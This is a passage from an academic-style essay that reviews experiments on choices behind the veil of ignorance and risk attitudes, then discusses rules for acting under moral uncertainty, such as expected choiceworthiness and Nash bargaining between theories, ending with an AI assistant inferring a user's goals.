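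A relative risk aversion of 2 to 3, applied to these earnings, would mean transferring about 7 units, more than twice what the students transferred in their own gamble. The two measurements need not conflict, because losing a few euros hardly affects anyone's standard of living, whereas a fall in income from $40,000 to $20,000 does. But a planner could not use the number from one setting in the other.

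Another way to remove the chooser's own risk is to pay her a fixed amount. Hong and colleagues (2015) did this in an experiment where the chooser divided money between two other people. About 60 per cent of participants leaned towards the larger total rather than the more equal division. Hörisch objects to this kind of design because the chooser can impose a very low payoff on somebody else while staying safe, whereas behind the veil she might receive it herself.

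### Averages that hide opposite tastes

In *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2011) concluded that risk aversion alone can explain choices behind the veil. In each of 24 rounds, 192 students at the University of Alicante, who earned about €12 each, picked one of four pairs of prizes. One group chose behind the veil, a second chose among the same pairs as lotteries for themselves alone, and a third knew before choosing whether they would get the larger or the smaller prize.

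Frignani and Ponti scored options by a formula like the one above. The estimated penalty was 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 for the lotteries, which leaves only 0.031 for ι. This difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, so the researchers could not rule out that the true difference was zero. With either penalty, the average student would prefer Compromise to One-sided, since One-sided scores 3.61 with the first and 3.74 with the second. Students who knew their position had a penalty of 0.267, so they disliked inequality even when they faced no risk.

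Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, compared the choices each person made behind the veil with those the same person made for themselves alone. At Xiamen University, 92 students made 40 choices of each kind, in matching pairs. They used a slider to divide a pie chart into a high and a low reward. Raising the low reward by one unit lowered the high reward by one to five units, depending on the round. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 80 decisions at random and paid students according to it. The average payment was 55 yuan, then about $9, plus a small fee for attending.

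On average, students gave 30.38 units to the low position in their own gamble and 30.26 behind the veil. Individual students differed sharply, so the similar averages don't show that they were indifferent to inequality. One took large risks with her own money but chose nearly equal shares behind the veil. Another insured herself heavily, even when it was expensive, but behind the veil she chose very unequal shares with a larger total.

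Heufer and colleagues classified the students by testing whether the difference between their two sets of choices was larger than chance would explain. They found that 24 students preferred equality, 17 preferred a larger total and 51 showed no clear difference. A second method compared the shapes of each student's preferences in the two settings without assuming a particular formula. By this method, 30 students preferred equality, 26 preferred a larger total, 16 had the same preferences in both settings, and 20 leaned towards equality in some rounds and a larger total in others. These counts depend on how much error the method allows for. With a tolerance of 5 per cent of the budget, it could not distinguish between the preferences in the two settings for 65 of the 92 students.

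The Alicante and Xiamen results are therefore compatible. Frignani and Ponti assigned different people to the veil and the lotteries, so they could compare only the groups, and opposite tastes within a group may have cancelled out. Hörisch's results also resemble theirs if we compare only the overall averages, since 3.07 and 3.48 do not differ significantly. The difference becomes significant when Hörisch compares each student's two choices, and it comes from the women. She tested only one rate of exchange between the positions. In Alicante, women were slightly less averse to spread behind the veil than men, so the gender difference may be specific to the Mannheim students or to Hörisch's design.

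Heufer and colleagues also found that the three groups made similar choices in their own gambles. Students who preferred equality were no more cautious with their own money than those who preferred a larger total. With only 92 participants, the test could have missed a modest relationship. But if the finding holds, we cannot predict how much inequality people will accept for others from how much insurance they buy for themselves. Harsanyi's observer, who treats the chance of being B like any other risk, would then be a poor description of many real people.

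### Life satisfaction instead of money

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults in an online survey to rate the whole lives of five imaginary people from 0 to 10. The best-off person loved her job, family and sport, and the worst-off was lonely, short of money and too ill to work.

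The participants then chose between keeping a middling life for certain and risking a worse one for a chance of a better one. In the personal version, they made a medical decision about themselves. In the policy version, one policy gave everyone the middling life, while the other made some people better off and others worse off. Participants read a reminder that the policy would affect them too, in a way they could not predict. If a participant refused a gamble, the survey lowered the chance of the worse life, which started at one half and went as low as one in a million.

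Leaving aside gambles that involved death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality in society. About 73 per cent were at least as averse to inequality as to risk. The median results correspond to accepting a 31 per cent chance of the worse life for oneself but only a 20 per cent chance for society. Political views made no detectable difference. The researchers think this may be because the questions did not mention money or the present distribution.

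People who were more averse to personal risk also appeared more averse to inequality, with a correlation of 0.62. This doesn't show that the two attitudes are related, so it need not contradict the Xiamen results. The policy would affect the participants too, so their answers combined both attitudes, as veil choices always do. Even if the two attitudes were independent and varied equally across people, their sum would have a correlation of 0.71 with aversion to risk.

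We can also use these answers to estimate roughly what concave transform the participants would apply. On a scale where the worse life is 0 and the better life is 1, the median personal choice implies a vNM utility of 0.69 for the middling life. The median policy choice implies a value of 0.80. Raising 0.69 to the power of 0.6 gives 0.80, so the typical policy choice resembles a transform slightly milder than the square root. This transform is applied to utilities that already include people's own caution, an extra step that Harsanyi's theorem rules out.

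Cooper and colleagues used the answers to calculate Atkinson's equal amount for British life satisfaction, which averages 7.45. The participants' average personal choices imply that everyone having 6.99 would be as good as the present distribution, while their average policy choices imply a figure of 6.53. Using the median policy choices lowers the figure to 5.69, but most of that drop may come from people treating tiny probabilities as larger than they are. A standard correction for this reduced the largest gap between the equal amount and the average from 1.76 points to 0.74. The researchers had to extrapolate the correction because they found no studies that had measured it for chances below one in a hundred.

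All the choices were hypothetical, and the two versions differed in more than inequality. Participants imagined being a patient in one version and a policymaker responsible for many people in the other. The policymaker role may have made them more careful, whatever they thought about equality.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose how an AI assistant should treat a group. Across five online studies, 2,508 people played a tree-harvesting game, with rewards that depended on their results. Each participant belonged to a group of four in which some positions were much more productive than others. The assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those already well placed. Some participants chose before learning their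 position and others afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times higher behind the veil, and in the next three they were between two and four and a half times higher. Participants also tended to stand by this choice. After the game, the experimenters gave them new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now gain by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil still chose to help the worst off, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position.

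To find out why, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about risk and asked them to explain their choice. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether a participant mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent. They concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

The comparison is biased towards fairness, though, because the risk questionnaire measured a general attitude, while the mentions of fairness came from people explaining the choice that the researchers wanted to predict. Someone who has just chosen to help the worst off can easily call that choice fair, even if she was mainly worried about being one of them. One participant combined the two concerns, writing that since she did not know which field she would get, she "might as well make it more fair for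 everyone".

None of the studies offered the same gamble to one person alone. The fourth came closest, because participants knew that the rest of their group were computer programs. The veil still made them more likely to help the worst off, although no other human could benefit. Either concern for their own position or a habit of choosing what sounds fair can explain this. Participants did mention fairness more often when they believed they were playing with people.

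The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants still saw a chart of the results. The veil then had no statistically significant effect. The original wording, which included helping the "most disadvantaged" players, may have encouraged participants to think about fairness. But this study had only 235 participants, so it may also have missed a real effect.

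### Equal chances when only one person can win

The veil experiments measure how people feel about unequal results. Diamond's coin toss raises the separate question of whether people value an equal chance of winning when the result will be unequal anyway.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) tested this by letting participants divide the chances of winning a prize between themselves and someone else. In one version, a single draw decided which of the two would win the whole prize, so giving away chances could not make the final result more equal. Someone who cared only about final results and even slightly preferred to be the winner would have kept every chance, but a substantial share of participants gave some away.

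Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating the Risk*, extended the test to six tasks. They paired 152 students at the University of Maryland, and one student in each pair divided 100 tokens. In the standard task, a gift of 30 tokens gave the recipient 30 for certain. In another, the same gift gave the recipient a 30 per cent chance of a prize worth 100. In a third, the two students competed for a single prize. A given gift had the same expected value in every task, so a student who compared only expected payoffs would have given the same amount each time.

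Students generally gave less when the recipient faced a risk, which a concern for expected payoffs alone cannot explain. But those who gave more in the standard task were also more likely to equalise chances in the other tasks, even when there was only one prize. Brock and colleagues concluded that people care about both chances and results, and suggested a weighted average of an ex ante score for chances and an ex post score for results, similar to the mixed rules of Gajdos and Maurin.

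Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on the paper, replied that a concern for chances might be enough to explain the results. They noted that the most relevant tasks did not differ significantly from one another, but did differ in what they disclosed about the dictators. They also objected that the argument assumes students are neutral towards risk, an objection that does not depend on any view about fairness. A 30 per cent chance of 100 tokens is worth less than 30 tokens to a cautious recipient, so a student who compares what the chances are worth may give a different amount even if she ignores final results.

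Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, support part of this objection. They prove that a risk-neutral dictator who cares only about final results should generally change her gift when the recipient's wealth becomes risky. Without risk neutrality, a change in giving is weaker evidence that she cares about final results. Brock and colleagues answered the comment in the same issue of the journal. The dispute does not affect the single-prize result, since both sides agree that some people share chances when they cannot share the prize.

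### Winning together or one at a time

Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, studied 320 adults from 20 villages in eastern Uganda. Each chose one of eight lotteries for herself and an anonymous partner. The safest paid 7,000 shillings for certain, and the riskiest paid either nothing or 22,000 shillings at even odds. Participants earned an average of about 11,000 shillings ($4), nearly three days' pay.

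Participants chose once knowing that both partners would have the same luck, and once knowing that one would win and the other would lose. These are the shared toss and the coin toss from the discussion of Fleurbaey's rule. In both cases the participant faces the same gamble and her choice affects a partner, so responsibility for someone else cannot explain a difference between them, as it could if a veil choice were compared with a gamble taken alone. The Ugandan participants picked safer lotteries when a partner was involved, even when both would get the same result. However, they always made the solo choice first, so the order may have affected their choices. Heufer and colleagues also cite several studies that found no such shift.

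About 33 per cent took less risk when one partner would win and the other lose, as people who dislike unequal results would. Another 26 per cent chose the same lottery both times. The largest group, 41 per cent, took more risk when the results would be unequal. Clist and colleagues call them "ex post inequality seeking", meaning they seek inequality after the draw.

The name may be misleading, because people can take more risk with opposite luck without liking inequality itself. If both partners choose the riskiest lottery, they always receive 22,000 shillings between them with opposite luck, but either 44,000 or nothing with shared luck. Someone who worries about both partners losing, or who is glad when at least one of them wins, will therefore take more risk with opposite luck. In a village where people share windfalls, a neighbour's win also provides some insurance. But participants behaved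 much the same whether their partner came from their own village or another one, which counts against the explanation that they expected a share of the partner's winnings.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. If people chose at random, 44 per cent would be classed as averse, 44 per cent as seeking and 12 per cent as indifferent. The actual answers differ clearly from this pattern, but only a slim majority of participants stayed in the same group with a second partner. In the second set of choices, slightly more people were averse than seeking. Still, many people responded to the difference between shared and opposite luck, some preferring one and some the other.

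Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, found that whether people dislike risk or inequality more can depend on whether the loss is of health or income. They interviewed members of the public in and around Madrid and Barcelona about an imaginary community of 1,000 people, all of whom would lose two weeks of health or income. Respondents could replace this with a larger loss for a random half of the community, or with an even chance that everybody would suffer the larger loss. Each person's own prospects were the same under both alternatives.

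For income, respondents disliked the unequal loss more than the shared risk, but for health they disliked the shared risk more. The instructions spread the weeks of illness over the year, so fear of everyone being ill at once does not explain the health result. In two earlier experiments, one with students judging risks to trapped miners and one with eight-year-olds dividing prizes, people preferred shared risk to inequality. The miners' lives were at risk, so the difference between health and income cannot be the whole explanation.

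If each person's utility depends only on her own result, Harsanyi's sum and the two square-root rules give the shared toss and the coin toss the same score, so they cannot reproduce a preference for either.

Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared toss higher. This matches the Spanish answers about income but not those about health, and the largest Ugandan group seemed to prefer the opposite.

### From attitudes to a welfare function

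A choice about money behind the veil of ignorance cannot by itself be evidence against Harsanyi, because his sum of utilities already favours equal incomes when extra money adds less and less utility. Experiments that pair each veil choice with a private gamble provide better evidence because they control for the curvature of the chooser's own utility. But they still have to assume that money matters to the other person in the same way as it does to her, and she may not believe this.

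A clear taste for equality that remains after this subtraction is still compatible with adding up utilities. Suppose the entries in the first table are utilities again, and A and B each lose a tenth of a point for every point of difference between them. One-sided then gives them 8.2 and 0.2, an average of 4.2, so Compromise has the higher plain average at 4.5. This result doesn't require a concave transform, because the dislike of inequality is now part of each person's utility. Broome treated the unfairness of losing without a chance in the same way.

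The same method must also count the tastes of people who welcome a larger total. If A and B each gain a tenth of a point for every point of difference, One-sided gives them 9.8 and 1.8, an average of 5.8, and the case for it becomes stronger. The best distribution would then depend on how many people of each type a society has. Someone who thinks B has a complaint about getting 1 will not accept that the complaint weakens when the neighbours enjoy seeing A do well.

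The popularity of an attitude also doesn't justify it. Few of Hörisch's students chose the equal division behind the veil, but unlike Rawls's parties, they knew their chances and were dividing a few euros. Buchak's observer would need to know the most caution that is reasonable, and a survey can only show how cautious people are.

Buchak's risk function, r, is also difficult to estimate from such choices. If utility is linear in money, her rule recommends transferring either nothing or 8 units in Hörisch's private gamble, depending on whether r(½) is above or below one third. Nearly two thirds of the students transferred some other amount. Their utility must therefore curve as well, and a single gamble cannot separate the effect of that curve from the effect of r.

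Cooper and colleagues found that most participants were more cautious when deciding for large populations than for themselves, and they suggest that AI systems making such decisions should also be more cautious than people are for themselves. But they also say that deciding whether this caution is a legitimate preference or a bias requires a normative judgement. If people refuse a one-in-a-million risk because they imagine it to be far more likely, a system that copies their choices will repeat their mistake.

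## Uncertainty between moral theories

Someone can know how her choice will affect everyone and still not know which moral theory to judge it by. The parties are then theories, each weighted by her credence in it, or how confident she is that it is true. The entries in the table measure choiceworthiness, the strength of her moral reasons for an option if that theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule, which means choosing the option with the highest plain average, weighted by her credences. If A and B are equally credible theories on a common scale, One-sided wins by 5 to 4.5.

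*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a harder case, Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are in shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries are in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the chooser blocks neither, some of each survive, and if she partly blocks both, debris kills them all. She splits her credence evenly between Peter Singer's view that a giraffe's life and a canary's count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary's life counts a quarter as much.

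| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row follows the published table, but the 6 giraffes and 12 canaries that survive in the story would be worth 18 and 9. Those values would give this option the highest average. With the published figures, it has a slightly lower average than blocking B.

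Blocking neither shaft is second best on both views, so anyone who chooses it knows she is not choosing the best option under the true theory. It may still be the sensible choice, because it avoids a large loss on either view. Someone who always acts on the most credible theory can never choose it. Under that rule, the right choice also depends on whether we count versions of a theory separately. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The rival is now the theory she finds most credible, although she is no more confident in it than before.

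### The likeness to ordinary uncertainty

The main argument for expected choiceworthiness is that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Suppose Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be worth spending a lot of money to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

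They also answer the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been different. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the digit is 7.

This argument supports treating moral uncertainty like ordinary risk, so it supports the plain average only if the plain average is right for ordinary risks. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if Buchak's theory is correct for ordinary risks, we should apply it to moral uncertainty too. With her function r(p) = p², Compromise would rank above One-sided, whether A and B are moral theories or states of the weather.

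In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects that moral theories disagree about how to treat risk. Someone unsure whether morality permits caution about ordinary risks would, by the likeness argument, also be unsure how to treat moral uncertainty. She would then need a rule for that uncertainty, and so on without end. Lloyd thinks she can stop the regress by being certain of a separate rule for moral uncertainty, but it is hard to see why she should be certain of that rule when she is unsure of so much else.

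Kaczmarek and colleagues add that a person torn between moral theories seems to need a good compromise more than a good gamble. They offer this as a reason to consider other rules rather than as a refutation.

### Finding a common unit

The averages in the table depend on the assumption that a giraffe's life has the same value on both views. We could equally assume this of a canary's life instead. Kagan's column then becomes 40, 20, 32 and 0, and the averages are 25 for blocking A, 20 for blocking B and 24 for blocking neither. The recommendation changes from blocking B to blocking A, though neither view has changed.

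Agreement between two theories about a case does not always fix an exchange rate between their scales. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which in their example values a life by its length in years, with the priority view, which values it by the square root of its length. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. If they are the same age, both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so we might set the value of saving one of them equal on the two scales. If the women are 16, saving one adds 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the priority scale, so one priority unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one adds 9 and 0.54, so one priority unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units.

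Other comparisons look easier. MacAskill and colleagues think that if two versions of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count, saving a human life is equally important on both. Lloyd replies that human welfare could just as well matter more on the version that counts only humans. He concludes that choiceworthiness can be compared only within a theory. If so, an average across theories has no meaning until we supply a common unit from outside them.

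Variance normalisation puts the theories on a common scale. For each theory, we subtract the options' average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. In Mining Safari, the standard deviation is 7.53 on Singer's view and half that on Kagan's. Equalising them has the same effect as halving Singer's column, which becomes 5, 10, 8 and 0. Blocking neither shaft now averages 8, and blocking A or B averages 7.5. The result is the same whether we count in giraffes or canaries. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the spread over all possible decisions, not just the available options, so a particular decision can still matter little on a given theory.

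Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalising the range, the gap between a theory's best and worst options. This gives the same answer for the four options in the mine, but in other cases it gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so she must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Under variance normalisation, the absolute ban has a smaller range, because so many of its options lie at the extremes.

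Lockhart defended his rule as fair competition between theories, like giving each voter one vote. Andrew Sepielli objected that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli where there is a fact about how much is at stake on each theory. Where there isn't, they keep a principle of "equal say", because any other unit would favour one theory without a reason. For example, if we set average and total utilitarianism equal for a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every population question in a world of billions. If we set them equal for a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost all of those answers.

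There are two arguments that theories have equal say only if their scores have equal variance. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory on which all options are equally good, since such a theory would have no influence on the choice. If we plot each theory's scores as a point, with one axis for each option, this distance is proportional to the theory's standard deviation. The second measures influence by how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory improves the expected result by that theory's own standard. If we start with no idea how credence is divided, this improvement is equal for all theories only when their variances are equal.

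Splitting one option into two trivially different versions changes the variances that the method uses. To fix this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, which is divided among its versions. Although the method gives each theory an equal say in the average, the option with the highest average may be the one that a particular theory ranks last, in this decision and in every similar one.

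### Giving each theory a share

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' case Torn Up, Jane wants to give away her fortune. According to one theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and according to another, she should support soup kitchens in her home town. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, which they call Proportionality. They point out that some large donors already appear to do something similar.

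Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and each theory values a dollar for its preferred cause five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If d per cent goes to deworming, the donation scores 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness is

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Expected choiceworthiness is highest when deworming gets everything, at 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split. It favours a proportional split only by coincidence, for example if the returns to each cause diminish at exactly the right rate.

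But proportionality can't be the whole answer. In Mining Safari, dividing the bricks evenly between the two shafts kills every animal. Or suppose Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment so that more happy people are born, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If she funds both, the effects cancel out, though she could have bought bed nets against malaria, which both theories would have approved of.

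Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in that theory. Each can spend the share as the theory recommends, or make a deal with the other. If several deals would benefit both, the model selects the one with the highest product of gains over the outcome without a deal. This is the Nash bargaining rule from the discussion of the veil. In the example with bed nets, let f, c and m be the fractions spent on fertility, contraception and malaria. The two theories' scores are

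10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, and both scores are 0. If all of it goes to malaria, both scores are 3, and their product, 9, is the highest available. In Torn Up, no deal benefits both representatives, so Jane splits the money 60–40.

When Jane cannot divide a choice, each representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding equals Jane's credence in that representative's theory. In Mining Safari, an even chance of blocking A or B is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to it in advance. Counting Kagan's scores in canaries would not change the best deal, because which deal has the highest Nash product does not depend on units.

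The same feature limits what Kaczmarek and colleagues call fanaticism. A tiny credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life can determine which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. But multiplying one theory's scores by any positive number does not change the bargain.

Lotteries are less attractive when the representatives cannot agree. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence that this would violate his rights. The model gives her a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select. But when there are only two options and no possible deal, this means choosing the option with the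 greater credence, however much is at stake on the other side.

Lloyd's own version gives the representatives property rights over the chooser's time as well as her money, and lets them trade over a lifetime. In one example, she finds two theories equally credible and has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. The most important cause on one theory can receive money only now, and the most important cause on the other only later. The outcome scores 750 on each theory if each representative spends half of both budgets, but 1,100 on each if one controls the whole budget now and the other controls the whole budget later.

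Lloyd also replaces the Nash product. He considers only deals that leave no representative worse off than having no deal and that cannot be improved for one representative without harming another. For each representative, he scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that the representative likes no better than it. He then selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. The method uses only the representatives' rankings of deals, so it can include theories that violate expected utility.

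Lloyd objects that the Nash product can penalise a theory for being cautious. Suppose the theory with 60 per cent credence values a donation at the square root of its size, and the whole budget goes to a lottery if there is no deal. The theory's representative accepts about half the money to avoid the lottery. If the representative instead owned 60 per cent of the money from the start, they would have no reason to accept less.

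### What the Nash product is cautious about

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves analysed the Nash rule for moral theories in a 2019 draft, without assuming that each theory owns a share. With credences p₁ and p₂, and scores d₁ and d₂ if there is no agreement, their rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the first theory's expected score over ordinary chance events, and u₂ is the second's. As behind the veil, the logarithm adds caution about which party counts (here, which theory is true) but not about ordinary chance events.

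Their example has two acts, two equally credible theories and two equally likely states of the world, with d₁ and d₂ both at zero.

| Act | Theory | State 1 | State 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | T₁ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a | T₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| b | T₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | T₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. Their Nash products are 1.5 for a and 1.41 for b, so the rule selects a. (The draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.) Yet across all combinations of theory and state, both acts offer an even chance of 2 or 1. The rule selects a only because, under a, each theory has good results in some states and bad results in others. An ex ante rule favours Diamond's coin toss between persons for the same reason.

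The rule can also justify splitting a donation. Suppose James has 100 units to donate and is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals does more good. He gives half his credence to each of two theories, and on each theory, only money for its own cause has value. An equal split gives each cause 50 units. Tossing a fair coin and giving everything to the winner gives each cause an expected 50, so the rule ranks splitting and tossing equally. If his credences are unequal, the rule ranks a split in proportion to them equally with a coin toss weighted the same way.

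Cotton-Barratt and Greaves count this against the rule. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets the whole amount. They suspect that either extra money is worth less to each cause as it receives more, or the desire to split is mistaken. Lloyd is less sure that being indifferent between splitting and tossing is implausible.

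An ex post rule would rank the split above the toss. If we average square roots after the coin has landed, the split scores 7.07 and the toss scores 5. But that rule would also reject some ordinary risks that every theory recommends taking, just as it rejected the shared toss that A and B both wanted. So a chooser who wants to respect the theories' agreement about those risks can't use it.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one choice. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence evenly between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

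| Plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, the Nash rule selects the second plan, which is nearly the best on both theories. If she considers them one at a time, the rule requires a coin toss for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the second plan either way. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be all the plans Jenny can decide on now. She can decide on a combination of two acts, but not on a plan for the rest of her life. This resolves Jenny's case, but someone with a better memory or more patience might have different obligations because she can consider longer plans.

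The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to expected choiceworthiness. The published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, concludes that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Whether to be averse to moral risk

If the likeness argument is right, the Nash rule's extra caution about moral uncertainty needs a special justification. One possible justification is that it is reckless to risk doing something terrible. Chelsea Rosenthal compares an act that may be extremely good or morally horrific with one that may be mildly good or mildly bad. She thinks choosing the first is sometimes too reckless, even if both have the same expected choiceworthiness. But this example supports caution about high stakes in general, and Zhao notes in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that her considerations apply equally to ordinary uncertainty.

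Zhao argues that we should nearly always ignore such risks when they are ordinary. In one of his cases, a rescuer can save four trapped hikers for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten or none. Many people would choose to save the four. But if rescuers faced a hundred such choices with independent results, always gambling would have a 97.2 per cent chance of saving more people than always playing safe. Almost everyone would therefore prefer that rescuers always gamble, and Zhao thinks each person should follow the policy they would prefer for the whole series. The decisions don't have to be identical, as long as their risks are independent and no single decision outweighs the rest.

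He adds that the argument cannot extend to moral uncertainty, because the true theory is the same on every occasion. Suppose someone in the running example chooses One-sided a hundred times. If a separate coin toss determines each result, her total will probably be close to 500, and it has about a 90 per cent chance of exceeding the 450 she would get from Compromise. But if A and B are moral theories, repeating the choice multiplies the stakes without reducing the risk, because her total is 900 if A is true and 100 if B is true.

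A cautious person can therefore accept Zhao's argument about rescues and still prefer Compromise when she is unsure which theory is true. This removes one argument for ignoring moral risk but does not show that caution is required. The point is also weaker across a whole life, where decisions about animals, promises and future generations may depend on partly separate moral questions, so mistakes about some could offset successes on others.

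Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) argues against hedging between moral theories. His counterexample concerns someone who is unsure how averse to risk she morally ought to be. To illustrate with the running example, suppose two theories agree about the value of every certain result, but one ranks gambles by their average and the other by their average square root. Even odds of 9 or 1 are worth a sure 5 on the first theory and a sure 4 on the second. If she averages these amounts, she treats the gamble as worth a sure 4.5 and so acts on an intermediate degree of caution that neither theory recommends.

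Nissan-Rozen concludes that someone unsure which moral theory is right cannot plausibly take account of both moral and ordinary uncertainty. That would count against the Nash product as well as the average. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the argument depends on a dominance principle, which someone unsure how cautious to be has no reason to accept. Moderate caution does seem natural for a person undecided between more and less. But the calculation used sure amounts as the common unit for both theories, and a different unit could break the tie in either direction.

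### Whether a theory can be wronged

If Jane's credences stay at 60 and 40 per cent, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming every year. The soup kitchens never receive anything, even though she thinks it quite likely that they are the better cause.

This might be unfair for a reason suggested by Lloyd's comparison of moral uncertainty to being pulled in different directions by different parts of oneself. The claimant is then the part of Jane that cares about her neighbours, rather than an abstract doctrine, and it seems wrong for such a large part of her moral outlook to have no effect on what she does. Ownership also explains why she should give exactly 60 per cent to deworming, which caution alone does not. Suppose that, on each theory, only money for its own cause matters. A cautious chooser who averages square roots would give deworming 69 per cent,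 and one who averages logarithms would give it 60. The representatives' shares depend only on Jane's credences, however cautious she is.

The case against proportional shares starts from Sepielli's point that only people can be treated unfairly. Proportional shares would not remedy any wrongs to people here. If the deworming theory is true, some children stay ill because Jane gave 40 per cent of her money to the other cause, and it would be hard to justify this to them by saying that fairness to a false theory required it. If the soup kitchen theory is true, hungry people in her town may have a complaint about the meals they missed, but that complaint does not depend on how often Jane acted on the theory that favoured them.

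There is still a reason to worry about never acting on one of the theories. If Jane gives everything to deworming each year, there is a 40 per cent chance that all her giving goes to the wrong cause. Splitting the money guarantees that some of it reaches the right one. A cautious person who treats the theories as possible outcomes of a gamble therefore has a reason to split.

Lloyd's treatment of changing beliefs also fits that reading better. In his model, one theory's representative may give up money today in return for control of more money tomorrow. If Jane has largely abandoned that theory by tomorrow, its representative loses most of what it was promised, because Lloyd thinks her past credences should not govern her present choices. We likewise stop acting on an old probability when new evidence changes it. But if a neighbour had lent Jane the money, she would still owe it to him after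 she stopped sharing his opinions.

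## One user with several possible goals

A traveller asks an AI assistant for an itinerary. She knows whether she prefers museums or restaurants, but the assistant has to consider two possible goals, only one of which is hers. Suppose One-sided is a museum plan, worth 9 to her if she has goal A (museums) and 1 if she has goal B (restaurants). Reversed is a restaurant plan, worth 1 under goal A and 9 under goal B. Compromise is a mixture, worth 4.5 under either goal.

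### From clues to a plan

The assistant can give each goal a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would say what the traveller has said, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first, and she mentions that she likes staying out late. If 20 per cent of people with goal A and 60 per cent of people with goal B would say this, the probability of goal B rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

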